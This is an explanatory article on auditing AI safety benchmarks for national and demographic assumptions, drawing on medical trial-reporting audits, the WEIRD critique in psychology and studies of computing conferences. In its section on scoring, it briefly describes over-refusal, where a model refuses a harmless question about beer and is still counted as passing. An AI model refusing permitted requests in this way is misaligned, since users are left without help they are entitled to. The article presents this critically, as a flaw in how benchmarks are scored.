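# Auditing AI safety benchmarks for unstated national and demographic assumptions

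## What does a reporting audit look for in a safety benchmark?

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, meant to measure whether an AI system behaves harmfully. Testers run a model on the items, count the harmful replies and publish the result, which buyers, regulators and other researchers use to compare models. For example, the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a new one the firm made, and rates models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

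A safety benchmark depends on a decision about what counts as harm, which is why *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls such benchmarks normative rather than descriptive. Unlike the answers in a mathematics benchmark, ideas of harm vary with law, language, religion and custom. If the people who write and label the items all come from one country, the benchmark may partly measure conformity with that country's rules, and someone who sees only the score cannot tell.

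Medical researchers have long dealt with a related problem, which is that some published studies don't explain how they were run. One of their remedies is to sample papers and count how many state a given design choice. The same method might help show whether safety benchmarks carry assumptions that hold for some countries or groups but not for others.

### The parts of a safety benchmark

A test item is the text a tester sends to the model, usually a question or request. An invented example is "I'm 19 and out for pizza tonight. Which beer should I order?" Teams write items by hand, buy them from contractors or generate them in bulk. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Its builders wrote 725 sentence fragments and put them into 32 templates,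 such as "How do I" and "Should I", to produce 43,090 items.

Each item belongs to a category in a harm taxonomy, the list of things that a benchmark counts as harmful. Seven of the 13 categories in the 2024 MLCommons taxonomy had tests, including violent crimes, hate, and suicide and self-harm. Its category of non-violent crimes included the purchase of illegal or highly regulated goods. A team using a similar taxonomy might put the question about beer in that category.

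Suppose the model recommends a light lager. Annotators, the people who write test items or label responses, can disagree about whether that reply is safe because the legal age for buying alcohol is 21 in the United States and 18 in Portugal. An annotator in Chicago marks the reply unsafe, while one in Lisbon sees nothing wrong with it. If every annotator lives in Chicago, the dataset will contain only the label "unsafe", with no sign that annotators elsewhere might disagree.

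People are too slow to read every reply in a large test, so much of the labelling falls to a judge model, an AI model that scores responses in place of a person. Vidgen and colleagues collected 560,170 responses from chat models and ran them through a judge model called LlamaGuard, which flagged 4.8% as unsafe. Three annotators then checked 1,320 of the responses, half of them flagged and half not. LlamaGuard's label matched the annotators' majority label in 70.4% of that sample. Among the responses that it had flagged, the annotators considered only 54.2% unsafe. (Flagged responses were much rarer in the full set, for which the authors estimated an accuracy of 85.6%.)

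Researchers often report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people gave the same label with how often they would by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three annotators averaged a high 0.79, but all three had instructions to assume a user in North America or Western Europe, so the figure shows only that they applied one standard consistently. Annotators in Lagos or Jakarta who assumed a local user might have agreed just as well on different labels.

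The score combines the labels into a number, usually a simple proportion. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. In the pizza example, every model that recommends a lager has one response counted as unsafe. A model that declines to discuss beer passes, although it has refused a harmless request from the user in Lisbon (an over-refusal).

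A few such items can matter when the threshold is strict. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, whose top grade allows at most 0.1% of responses to break the rules. The official test has 12,000 prompts, so the limit is 12 responses, and 13 items like the one about beer would be enough to keep a model from getting the grade. Such items matter less for the lower grades, which depend on a comparison with a reference system that answers the same prompts, because a distortion that affects both systems alike would partly cancel out.

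### Encoded assumptions and unstated defaults

The item about beer contains an encoded assumption, which is a feature of a benchmark that holds for some countries or groups but affects the score as if it held for all. This assumption comes from law and makes the benchmark too strict for Portugal.

An unstated assumption can also come from custom and make a benchmark too lenient. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether to buy a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. The Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds the same as one for seeing someone off at a funeral, so a good reply mentions the risk of offence. Annotators who didn't know this would accept a yes without that warning. MLCommons adds that a single "violating" or "non-violating" label hides how much people would disagree about an item, even when the dataset's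 creators have defined their hazards in great detail.

An unstated default is a choice, such as English or US law, that authors make without naming it. The term describes a gap in a paper, whereas an encoded assumption is a property of the test. The two often occur together because people rarely think to mention what seems normal to them. Either can also occur without the other, which accounts for much of the difficulty of auditing benchmarks.

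### Conduct, reporting and content

A reporting audit samples published papers and counts which design choices each one states. It is a type of methodological study, the general term health researchers use for research about research. *A tutorial on methodological studies* defines these as studies that evaluate the design, analysis or reporting of other research reports. *Mapping the nomenclature, methodology, and reporting of studies that review methods* gives the typical medical example of assessing how closely papers adhere to CONSORT, the checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should state.

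A reporting audit checks whether each benchmark paper states facts such as the language of the items and the country where the annotators live. The auditors would first write a codebook, the set of questions and allowed answers that they apply to every paper. Two people would code the same papers separately, and their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, would show whether they had understood the questions in the same way. The result is a count, for instance that 40 out of 100 papers give the annotators' country. The same procedure works for evaluation reports, such as system cards, in which a developer or institute describes its tests of a particular model.

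A count like that covers only what the authors reported. It doesn't establish what they did, because a team may have recruited annotators in five countries and never mentioned it. It also doesn't establish what the test items contain. That requires a content audit, which is a study of the items themselves and of the places, laws and groups they mention.

How well a study is reported can differ from how well it was conducted, as a small discrepancy in the 2024 MLCommons paper shows. Vidgen and colleagues say they tested 13 models in the body of the paper and 14 in an appendix. The correct number is almost certainly 13, because the total of 560,170 responses is exactly 13 times the 43,090 items. But the reader has to work that out, and the medical statistician Douglas Altman held that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done" (quoted with approval by Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues,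 2020, in *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*).

Full reporting does not remove a national assumption from a benchmark. Suppose the team behind the beer question reports that it wrote the items in American English, labelled them under US law and hired all its annotators in Chicago. An auditor would tick every box in the codebook. The benchmark would still count a friendly answer to a 19-year-old in Lisbon as unsafe, and anyone who used its score to rank models for worldwide use would adopt the same assumption.

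An item in a badly reported benchmark may still encode no national assumption. Suppose another team asks models whether it is all right to bring a lit charcoal grill indoors when it rains. The team's paper names no language or country and does not describe the annotators, so the auditor leaves every box empty. But the answer is the same in every country, because carbon monoxide is poisonous everywhere, and the published files contain the question in thirty languages.

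Medical researchers have run into the same confusion with their own checklists. A reporting guideline, as *Transparent and accurate reporting increases reliability, utility, and impact of your research* explains, sets out the minimum that readers need for a clear account of what researchers did and found. Auditors then began to add up the checked items and treat the total as a measurement. In *Reporting checklists are used as measurement tools for assessing quality*, Puljak (2019) replied to critics of one such audit, which Puljak had co-authored, and conceded that nobody had validated the checklists for this purpose. Puljak also agreed that the audit's total score gave every item equal weight and that the auditors had not measured agreement between raters. An audit of safety benchmarks would have the same weaknesses. A paper that names its language but not the law behind its labels would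 earn the same total as one that does the reverse, although omitting the law may do less harm in a test about charcoal grills than in one about alcohol.

### A benchmark with a stated scope

Some authors say for whom their benchmark is valid. The 2024 MLCommons paper includes a datasheet, a short questionnaire on a dataset's origin, contents and intended uses. In it, Vidgen and colleagues wrote that the prompts are only in English and that the dataset covers only the "geographical and cultural context of Western Europe and North America". This is unusually explicit, since about half of English-only safety papers do not name their language. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they examined (34%) describe their blind spots.

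Other parts of the 2024 paper are consistent with the statement. Its hate category is based on groups that discrimination law protects in the United States, California and the United Kingdom, and the annotators' instructions named the same two regions as the datasheet. A reader in Jakarta could see at once that the results might not apply there. The datasheet leaves open whether the harm taxonomy would work elsewhere. Vidgen and colleagues had tried to base it on international norms so that it would suit many cultures, and they noted that this still needed testing.

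MLCommons has since replaced that benchmark with version 1.0, named AILuminate. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists AILuminate safety tests in English, French and Chinese. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes MLCommons staff, introduces a set of 6,448 prompts from six Asia-Pacific countries. For its research on tests with images, MLCommons is also adapting AILuminate's 12 hazard categories to each region instead of just translating them, on the grounds that what counts as harmful can differ significantly between cultures.

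Version 1.0 is a real counterpart to the example paper about beer. Ghosh and colleagues meant its standard as a baseline for models in every region, and the benchmark treats all locales alike. In their list of limitations, they disclose that a global, multilingual team wrote the prompts and evaluator guidelines in American English and in line with US cultural norms. The paper would do well on language and culture in a reporting audit, even though the benchmark, by their own account, applies one country's norms to everyone.

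Finding out how many individual items depend on those norms requires a content audit, which outsiders can only partly carry out. MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to them. It has also drawn a practice set of the same size from the same pool, and it has published a tenth of that set and provides the rest on request. It withholds the exact judge models and the rule for combining their verdicts, so an outside auditor must rely on the authors' description of both.

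## What did audits of medical trials find, and what made them possible?

Researchers have sampled medical papers and counted their faults since at least 1929. That year Halbert Dunn, a doctor who later worked as a statistician, reviewed 200 papers from American journals and concluded that about half should not have been published as they stood. His review may have been the first of its kind to be published, according to *A history of the evolution of guidelines for reporting medical research* (Altman and Simera, 2015). In 1966 Schor and Karten, a statistician and a medical student, examined papers from ten widely read journals and judged that almost 73% of the reports they read contained conclusions without a valid justification.

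Reviewers like these often couldn't judge the methods because they couldn't find out what the methods were. In 1963, Glick looked at 29 psychiatric studies and found that some gave no length of treatment and others gave only "at least two months" or "from one to several months". Nobody can repeat or properly assess a treatment from such a description. Auditors therefore began to count what authors had stated as well as what they had done. Altman and Simera cite a tally of 177 reviews of trial reports from 1987 to 2007, more than half of them from after 2002.

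### Why a missing sentence came to matter

Allocation concealment helps to explain why people cared about these counts. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment. For this to work, the person who enrols patients must not know which treatment comes next. A doctor who knows that the next place is for the new drug may save it for a patient who looks likely to recover, and the drug will then seem better than it is. Researchers conceal the next treatment by using, for example, sealed, opaque envelopes or a central office that assigns treatments by telephone.

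In *Randomisation and baseline comparisons in clinical trials* (1990), Altman and Doré reviewed 80 trial reports from four leading general journals and found no clear evidence of randomisation in 30% of them. In *Assessing the quality of randomization from reports of controlled trials* (1994), Schulz and colleagues reviewed 206 reports from four obstetrics and gynaecology journals. Only 23% showed that the researchers had concealed the allocation.

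Some of the published numbers were hard to explain by poor writing alone. When patients are assigned to two groups at random, about 5% of comparisons of the groups' starting characteristics should be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. In the obstetrics trials that ran such tests, only 2% were. The treatment and control groups were also closer in size than would normally happen by chance. Schulz and colleagues thought that some researchers might have adjusted the groups by hand or left out comparisons that showed significant differences.

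A team might still have concealed its allocation and not mentioned it. In *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), Schulz and colleagues tested whether trials that left out this information had different results. They took 250 trials from 33 meta-analyses in a database on pregnancy and childbirth. A meta-analysis pools the results of trials on the same question. They compared the trials whose authors reported adequate concealment with the rest, using the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an event, such as a premature birth, between the treated and untreated groups. Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%, and trials with a missing or incomplete description of concealment exaggerated it by 30%.

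The 30% figure matters most for a reporting audit because it shows that papers that left out this information tended to have more flattering results. It doesn't show which of those teams had failed to conceal allocation, but it gave auditors a reason beyond tidiness to count omissions.

Later estimates are smaller. In *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017) used 2,443 trials in 228 meta-analyses from many areas of medicine. They found that trials with poor or unclear concealment exaggerated treatment effects by about 8% on average. If a treatment's well-concealed trials gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the others would give about 0.74. Roughly nine in ten of those other trials had unclear rather than poor concealment, so the estimate mostly concerns poor reporting.

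Savović and colleagues also note that four earlier studies had found an effect of concealment and several others had not. Their own data came from judgements by many review authors, who probably did not all apply the same criteria. The link between omission and bias seems real on average, but the 30% figure from obstetrics is probably too high for medicine as a whole.

### The CONSORT checklist

In December 1994 two groups independently published lists of what a trial report should contain. One group had met to design a scale for scoring the quality of trials, but turned to writing reporting recommendations after Tom Chalmers argued that poor reporting undermined any such assessment. Drummond Rennie, the deputy editor of *JAMA*, then proposed that the two groups combine their lists. Their representatives met in Chicago in 1996 and produced the CONSORT statement. Altman's editorial on it,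 *Better reporting of randomised controlled trials*, describes 21 items and a flow chart of patients' progress through the trial.

The CONSORT group revised the checklist in 2001 and 2010. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) set out the current version, which has 30 items, in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They developed it by running a three-round survey, in which 317 people rated possible changes in the first round, and then holding a meeting of 30 experts. Authors should now report, among other things, the countries and sites where the trial took place and a table of the participants' demographic characteristics.

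In the 2025 revision, Hopewell and colleagues also moved generalisability, or external validity, from its own item into the item on limitations, which also covers bias and imprecision. Generalisability is whether a finding holds for people and settings other than those studied. An auditor who codes the limitations item as a whole could mark it as met for a paper that discusses a small sample but never mentions other populations. Anyone adapting the checklist to ask about national assumptions would do better to keep generalisability as a separate item.

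Reporting improved after 1996, at least in prominent journals. *Are Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Improving over Time* (To, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined 284 trials of treatments for chronic conditions from ten high-impact journals. The share that adequately described allocation concealment rose from 32% in 1995 to 58% in 2010, and the share with a flow chart rose from 6.5% to 84%. This trend can't establish that the checklist caused the change.

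### Papers compared with plans

An auditor can use a checklist to see whether researchers stated their main outcome, but not whether it was the one they had planned to measure. The auditor needs the trial's protocol to check that. Researchers write this plan before the trial starts, listing the outcomes they will measure and usually marking one or more as primary, meaning that the trial will be judged by them.

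For *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues obtained protocols from two Danish ethics committees, whose files for 1994 and 1995 covered 274 randomised trials. For the 102 trials that had led to published papers, the team compared 3,736 outcomes between the protocols and the 122 resulting papers. Of the 82 trials with a defined primary outcome, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy, such as a primary outcome that was dropped, newly introduced or demoted to secondary status. None of the papers acknowledged the change.

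The evidence was mixed on whether researchers switched to outcomes that had worked. The changes favoured statistically significant results in 16 of the 51 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and in the rest the direction was mixed or unclear. There was a clearer bias in how fully researchers reported outcomes. For a treatment's benefits, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for significant results as for non-significant ones. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which researchers fully report 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the others. For harms, the odds ratio was 4.7, though it was based on only 18 trials.

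The Danish team also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes out of their papers. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents showed that all 42 had. Auditors of safety benchmarks who write to authors to fill gaps should expect some wrong answers.

In late 2015 a group at Oxford repeated the comparison on new papers as they appeared. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct. Trial authors correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

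The team found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the trials (87%) and sent the journal a letter about each one. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published most of its letters, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors held views that contradicted the guideline they had endorsed. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for instance, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

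Each trial took between one and seven hours to audit, with a second researcher and then a senior colleague checking the first one's coding. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. For the others, Goldacre and colleagues used trial registries, public databases where researchers enter their planned outcomes in advance, as the law requires in the United States and several other places. They put all their coding sheets online so that authors and editors could challenge them, and learned of two mistakes among 756 recorded discrepancies. There may have been others that nobody pointed out, but few audits are open to this much checking.

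### A language model as auditor

At several hours per paper, an audit can cover a few hundred papers at most. For *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read the papers instead. They identified 53,137 open-access trial reports in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and obtained the full text of 21,041, published between 1966 and 2024. They ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on each article once for every CONSORT item. Each time, the model returned "met" or "not met", a rationale and a confidence level. The team discarded the judgements with only medium confidence, about 9% of the total.

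The share of items reported rose from 27% in articles from 1966 to 1990 to 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 to 2024. (The article counts for the four periods add up to 18,952, about 2,000 short of the total.) CONSORT did not exist before 1996, so the low early figure reflects a lack of guidance more than neglect. The share also varied by field, from 35% in pharmacology to 63% in urology and nephrology.

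The averages combine easy items that most articles reported with awkward ones that few did. About 96% of articles gave the scientific background and 89% stated specific objectives, but only 16% described how the researchers had concealed the allocation and 2.2% gave the protocol's location. Only 337 articles, or 1.6%, discussed external validity. If that is even roughly right, researchers almost never addressed whether their results would hold for other people. The same question applies to a safety benchmark from a single country.

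Srinivasan and colleagues first validated the model on 50 articles that people had already labelled. When it marked an item as met, it was right 97% of the time, but it found only 77% of the items that the articles contained. Its errors therefore made reporting look worse than it was, although removing less confident judgements probably reduced the problem.

Four reviewers, a clinician and three data scientists, then checked 2,210 of the model's judgements on 70 articles from the main sample. They rated 81% as correct, 10% as partly correct and 8% as incorrect. The 91.7% agreement that the team cites in its discussion includes the partly correct judgements. The team had ten of the articles checked twice to measure agreement between reviewers. Cohen's kappa was 0.64, which is well above chance but based on few articles. The reviewers also saw the model's answers and reasons while checking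 them, and might have agreed with it less often if they had coded the articles from scratch.

The model made two main kinds of error. First, it often coded events that had never happened as unreported. If a trial had kept to its protocol, for example, its report had no changes to describe, and the model marked the item as not met. The team dropped four items for this reason, including the one on changes to a trial's outcomes after it had begun. The Danish and Oxford teams had often found such changes by hand.

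The model also inferred where a study had taken place from its authors' affiliations. This error would be worse in an audit of safety benchmarks, because it would hide the omission that the auditor is looking for. If a team at Stanford doesn't say where its annotators live, a model might fill in "United States" from the title page. The audit would then wrongly record the location as reported. The location itself might also be wrong, since the team could have hired its annotators in Kenya.

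Results also depend heavily on which papers an auditor samples. Srinivasan and colleagues found 16% for allocation concealment, far below the 58% that To and colleagues found for 2010. Most of the gap probably comes from the samples, since the first covers six decades of open-access articles and the second covers a few months of leading journals. Some of it may come from the model's tendency to miss things.

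### Who took part in the trials

Other auditors have counted how often trial reports describe the participants, which is the nearest medical equivalent to asking who labelled a benchmark. *Reporting of Participant Race, Sex, and Socioeconomic Status in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Alegria, Sud and colleagues, 2021) examined all 688 trials that *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015 and 2019. Nearly all reported participants' sex, about half reported race (48% in 2015 and 51% in 2019, a difference that chance could explain), and fewer than 15% reported any measure of socioeconomic status, although a mention of education, income or occupation was enough to count.

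This audit itself rests on a national assumption. Alegria and colleagues sorted participants into the categories that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends, such as "American Indian or Alaskan Native", even though *The Lancet* is a British journal and all three journals publish trials from many countries. A trial in India that described its participants by caste and religion might count as not reporting race. Owusu-Addo, Bennor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Recruitment, retention and reporting of variables related to ethnic diversity* that terms appropriate in one country can be misleading or even illegal in another. An audit of safety benchmarks could easily make the same mistake, for instance by checking whether papers report annotators' race in American categories.

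Owusu-Addo and colleagues brought together 62 earlier reviews of ethnicity in trials. One of these covered 237 trials from high-impact journals and found that 49% reported race or ethnicity, close to the result from the three general journals. Variables such as language appeared in fewer than 5%. The reviews themselves were also limited, since 58 of the 62 searched only for studies in English.

US categories make more sense for trials that recruit only in the United States. In *Racial and Ethnic Reporting and Representation in US Alzheimer Clinical Trials*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) found 71 such trials of Alzheimer's drugs with published results from 1997 to 2023. The researchers in 35 of these trials (49%) reported no data on race or ethnicity, and the proportion did not improve over time. This omission is serious because Alzheimer's is nearly twice as common among older Black Americans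 as among older white Americans. In the trials that reported the share of white patients without specifying ethnicity, the median was 91%.

Whether a trial's results included data on race or ethnicity depended much on where they appeared. Of the 52 trials in peer-reviewed journals, 18 lacked these data. The other 19 trials were available only through a registry, a company report or a conference abstract, and 17 of them lacked the data. Developers of AI systems also publish their safety results in several forms, from long conference papers to short announcements. An auditor who pooled them all would partly be measuring how much space each format allowed.

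### What the audits depended on

Each of these audits started from a clearly defined set of papers, such as every trial in five journals over six weeks. The Danish team's set was more complete because the ethics committees' files also listed trials that were never published in a journal. Safety evaluations can only partly be collected this way. Yu and colleagues assembled 210 benchmarks for their review, but many evaluations appear in system cards and company blog posts, which the usual indexes of research papers don't cover.

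The CONSORT checklist allowed separate teams to count the same things and compare one decade with another. Hundreds of journals also backed it. Safety researchers have datasheets, like the one for the 2024 MLCommons benchmark, but no checklist that is as widely accepted.

Auditors could use registries and protocols to catch changes that no reader could have noticed from the published paper alone. Safety benchmarks seldom have a public plan written before the work began, but an auditor can often compare the paper with the published test items, and an equivalent check is hard to do in medicine.

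Trials are also fairly stable, which helped auditors. A trial has a start, an end and usually a registration number, and auditors can match its papers to it even when there are several, as there were for 15 of the 102 Danish trials. Safety benchmarks are less stable because their makers revise the items, the harm taxonomy and the judge model between versions. An auditor has to decide, for example, whether versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark are one benchmark or two.

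Finally, medical auditors had evidence that some omissions are associated with biased results. *Empirical evidence of bias* reported this association for allocation concealment. Later estimates were smaller, but they still gave auditors reason to treat a failure to describe concealment as more serious than a missing subheading. Safety evaluation has no equally well-established finding about papers that omit the language, the law or the annotators' country. Such a finding would be hard to obtain because two benchmarks for the same hazard usually differ in many other ways.

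## How did psychology and computing expose national samples presented as universal?

The medical audits counted how many trial reports describe their participants. Psychologists complained that articles in their own field usually did describe the participants but then drew conclusions about everyone. An article might say in its methods section that 120 undergraduates in Ohio took part, then explain how "people" respond to criticism.

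*The Neglected 95%* (2008), by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, examined six leading journals of the American Psychological Association and found that their authors, editors and samples were mostly American. Roughly 70% of the samples came from the United States, which has less than 5% of the world's population. A decade later, *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, by Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, re-examined the same journals. The use of American samples had fallen by about 10%, but mostly because the journals included more samples from Western Europe and other English-speaking countries. The journals now represented about 11% of the world's population.

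A narrow sample does little harm if people everywhere respond alike, just as the charcoal grill question had the same answer in every country. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that psychologists had assumed this similarity without checking. They reviewed studies comparing populations and found that results often varied substantially. They called the usual subjects WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and argued that they were often outliers.

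The WEIRD label caught on, but it is crude. According to an essay from the Association for Psychological Science, comparisons of WEIRD with non-WEIRD samples can mislead because they neglect the variation within each country. An audit of safety benchmarks that coded annotators only as Western or non-Western would have a similar problem, because it would put annotators from Chicago and Lisbon in the same category and miss disagreements between them.

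### Which countries appear in titles

Authors rarely state that they regard Americans as typical of humanity, so several teams looked for indirect evidence in article titles. Titles are short, and authors tend to use them for facts that limit a finding, such as a sample made up of children. Researchers can therefore compare how often titles name the country when the sample comes from a dominant country and when it comes from elsewhere. If titles include "in India" for Indian samples but name no country for American ones, someone evidently thought that only the Indian result needed a qualification.

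*Researchers assume white Americans are more representative of humankind than other groups* (Warren, 2020) describes an early study of this kind, led by Bobby Cheon in Singapore. Cheon's team collected 2,088 titles from 49 psychology journals, each naming the participants' nationality, culture, ethnicity or race. Only 14.7% referred to Americans, while 34.8% referred to people from other WEIRD regions and 50.5% to people from the rest of the world. In a second set of 945 titles that named a minority group, 85.4% were about minorities in the United States. The team found only 32 titles that specified white Americans.

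These percentages are shares of the titles that name an origin. They don't measure how often articles on Americans name the sample's origin, which also depends on how many such articles there are. Warren points out that most psychology samples are American, so a shortage of American studies can't explain the low share.

Kahalon, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Mentioning the Sample's Country in the Article's Title Leads to Bias*, used a better design. They took 855 articles from four journals of social psychology and gender research, published from 2015 to 2017, and coded both the sample's country and the title. This gave them a denominator for each group:

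| Origin of the sample | Articles | Titles that name the country | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 580 | 34 | 5.9% |
| Other WEIRD countries | 235 | 21 | 8.9% |
| Non-WEIRD countries | 40 | 19 | 47.5% |

Papers with American samples are the least likely to name the country in their titles, yet they account for 34 of the 74 titles that name one, more than any other group. Someone who had collected only those 74 titles might have concluded that authors label American samples most often.

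The gap between the United States and other WEIRD countries could be due to chance. The gap between either group and the non-WEIRD countries is far too large to be due to chance, although the last row contains only 40 articles. Kahalon and colleagues chose journals with a reputation for diverse samples to find even that many.

They also found that articles with the country in the title tended to have fewer citations, at least when the sample came from outside the United States. This link was fairly stable across different analyses, but it doesn't prove that the title was the cause, since articles that name a country in the title may also be about more local subjects. If the effect is real, researchers have a reason to keep the country out of the title. Benchmark developers who want worldwide adoption might be tempted to do the same.

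Benchmark titles can follow the same pattern. *BBQ: A hand-built bias benchmark for question answering* is a test of social bias written for English speakers in the United States. Its Korean counterpart is titled *KoBBQ: Korean bias benchmark for question answering*.

### Half a million articles

Psychologists might be unusual in this respect, because many hope to discover facts about the human mind in general. Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez (2022), in *North and South*, therefore looked for the pattern across the social sciences. They searched 560,893 English-language articles whose abstracts named at least one country. For each country, they divided its mentions in titles by its mentions in abstracts.

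The rate was about 42% for Europe and North America and 69% for China. In a statistical model that accounted for title length, subfield, number of authors and other features, the rate for a typical article on the United States was 23%. The size of a country's literature doesn't explain the difference, since China was among the three most-studied countries. Psychology had some of the lowest rates, below 40%, while political science and development studies had rates above 60%. The geographical gap also appeared within subfields.

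A program did the counting, and two assistants who checked a sample of 2,510 records by hand found that it had caught 94% of the titles that named a place. The study's most serious limitation was probably that it excluded articles whose abstracts named no country. Authors omit the United States from abstracts as well as titles, so the true gap may be larger than reported.

Some of the gap may have other explanations. Castro Torres and Alburez-Gutierrez suggest that authors may name China to advertise data that were once scarce in English-language journals. Editors or reviewers may also have asked for the country's name, and the published titles don't show who added it.

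*Revisiting North-South Disparities in Naming Practices* (Castro Torres, 2024) tested whether the gap in country names could arise because American authors write "in Chicago" where Chinese authors write "in China". The test was part of a larger replication with 11.9 million articles from 1960 to 2024. Among articles whose abstracts mentioned one of a country's three largest cities, the city also appeared in the title in 29% of cases for both the United States and the United Kingdom, 34% for India and 41% for China. This gap was smaller than the one for country names but went in the same direction. Articles on China were 1.8 to 2.7 times as likely as those on the United States to have the country in the title, depending on the discipline.

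All of these studies measure how prominently an article names its sample's country. An article with a general title may still give the country on its second page, and a reporting audit would correctly mark the country as stated. The title studies are useful because they show whose samples authors treat as a special case. An audit of benchmarks could record whether a paper states the country and whether it does so in the title, the abstract or only an appendix.

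### Samples with no country

Some articles don't give the country their samples came from. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) coded 661 quantitative papers from 2021 to 2023 in five journals of the British Psychological Society. The papers reported 1,293 samples and omitted the country for 13.1% of them. They reported gender for 95%, education for 53%, race for 37% and some indicator of socioeconomic status for 27%.

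Reporting norms varied greatly between neighbouring fields. Papers in the *British Journal of Developmental Psychology* reported socioeconomic status for 97% of samples, compared with 8% in the *British Journal of Psychology*. Both journals belong to the same society, so the difference probably reflects what researchers in each field consider relevant. Safety benchmarks also come from several research communities, so an audit that gave only an overall average could hide similar differences.

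Samples with no stated country can also distort an audit's main result. The *British Journal of Psychology* looked the least Western of the five journals, with 58% of its samples from Western countries, but it also had the highest share with no stated country, at 25.5%. Without those samples, its Western share rises to 78%, almost exactly the same as for the five journals together, so its apparent diversity came from poor reporting.

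### Two rules for authors

In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that papers include a statement of "constraints on generality" identifying the population to which the authors expect a finding to apply. One aim was to make replication fairer. If an article names no population, other researchers may reasonably assume that the finding holds very widely and test it on whomever they can recruit. Naming the population lets them sample from it and test the original claim properly.

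This requires more than a description of the sample. The team from Ohio would have to predict whether older Americans, or students in Japan, would give the same result, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. The datasheet for the 2024 MLCommons benchmark comes close to such a statement. The beer question's makers could write that their labels assume a legal drinking age of 21 and will be too strict where the legal age is lower.

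The linguist Emily Bender has made a simpler request, that anyone who works on language technology name the language they study, even if it is English. Researchers now call this the Bender rule. Those who work on Turkish or Thai generally follow it already, but those who work on English often present their methods as if they applied to language in general. A method may depend on features of English that other languages lack. A reporting audit can check the rule with a yes-or-no question, and many English-only safety papers break it.

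### Audits of computing conferences

Computer scientists have applied the WEIRD critique to their own conferences. In 2021 Sebastian Linxen and colleagues published an audit of the 2016 to 2020 proceedings of CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. They reported that 73% of study findings came from Western samples, which represented less than 12% of the world's population.

In 2023, Ali Akbar Septiandri and colleagues audited papers from FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, whose authors might be expected to be more alert to the problem. Of the 128 papers they analysed from 2018 to 2022, 84% drew all their participants from Western countries, and 63% drew them all from the United States.

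Those 128 papers made up about 31% of the proceedings. Septiandri's team had excluded papers that had no human participants or didn't make the participants' country clear. Excluding the second group is sensible in a study of where participants come from, but a reporting audit has to keep those papers, as Petrutiu and colleagues did, because its purpose is to count them.

### An audit of benchmark papers and their data

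The closest existing model for an audit of safety benchmarks is a study of benchmarks that test knowledge and reading. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) coded the reporting in 30 papers that introduced such benchmarks, then analysed the contents of 20 of the datasets.

The team chose the benchmarks by popularity. They took twenty from Papers with Code, a website that tracked machine-learning results, choosing the most-cited benchmarks that researchers were still submitting scores to. To find the other ten, they read developers' reports on 40 prominent language models and counted which benchmarks came up most often. This added tests that were too recent to have many citations but that developers used to promote their models.

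The codebook went through several drafts. Kraft first highlighted relevant passages in all the papers and grouped them under labels. At a workshop, two colleagues tried to apply the labels to two papers and took a long time to understand what the team wanted. Kraft and colleagues then rewrote the codebook as a questionnaire, with the labels as possible answers. Kraft coded every paper again with the questionnaire, and each paper also received an independent coding from one of 12 outside annotators.

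Cohen's kappa averaged 0.78 on the yes-or-no questions, which is high. The remaining disagreements were partly about concepts. The outside annotators thought four papers analysed social bias or toxicity in their data, but some had counted general data-quality checks as such analysis. Kraft and colleagues settled on three papers, and the results they report are mostly Kraft's own codes. An audit of national assumptions would probably produce similar disagreements on any question that requires judgement, such as whether a harm taxonomy follows one country's law.

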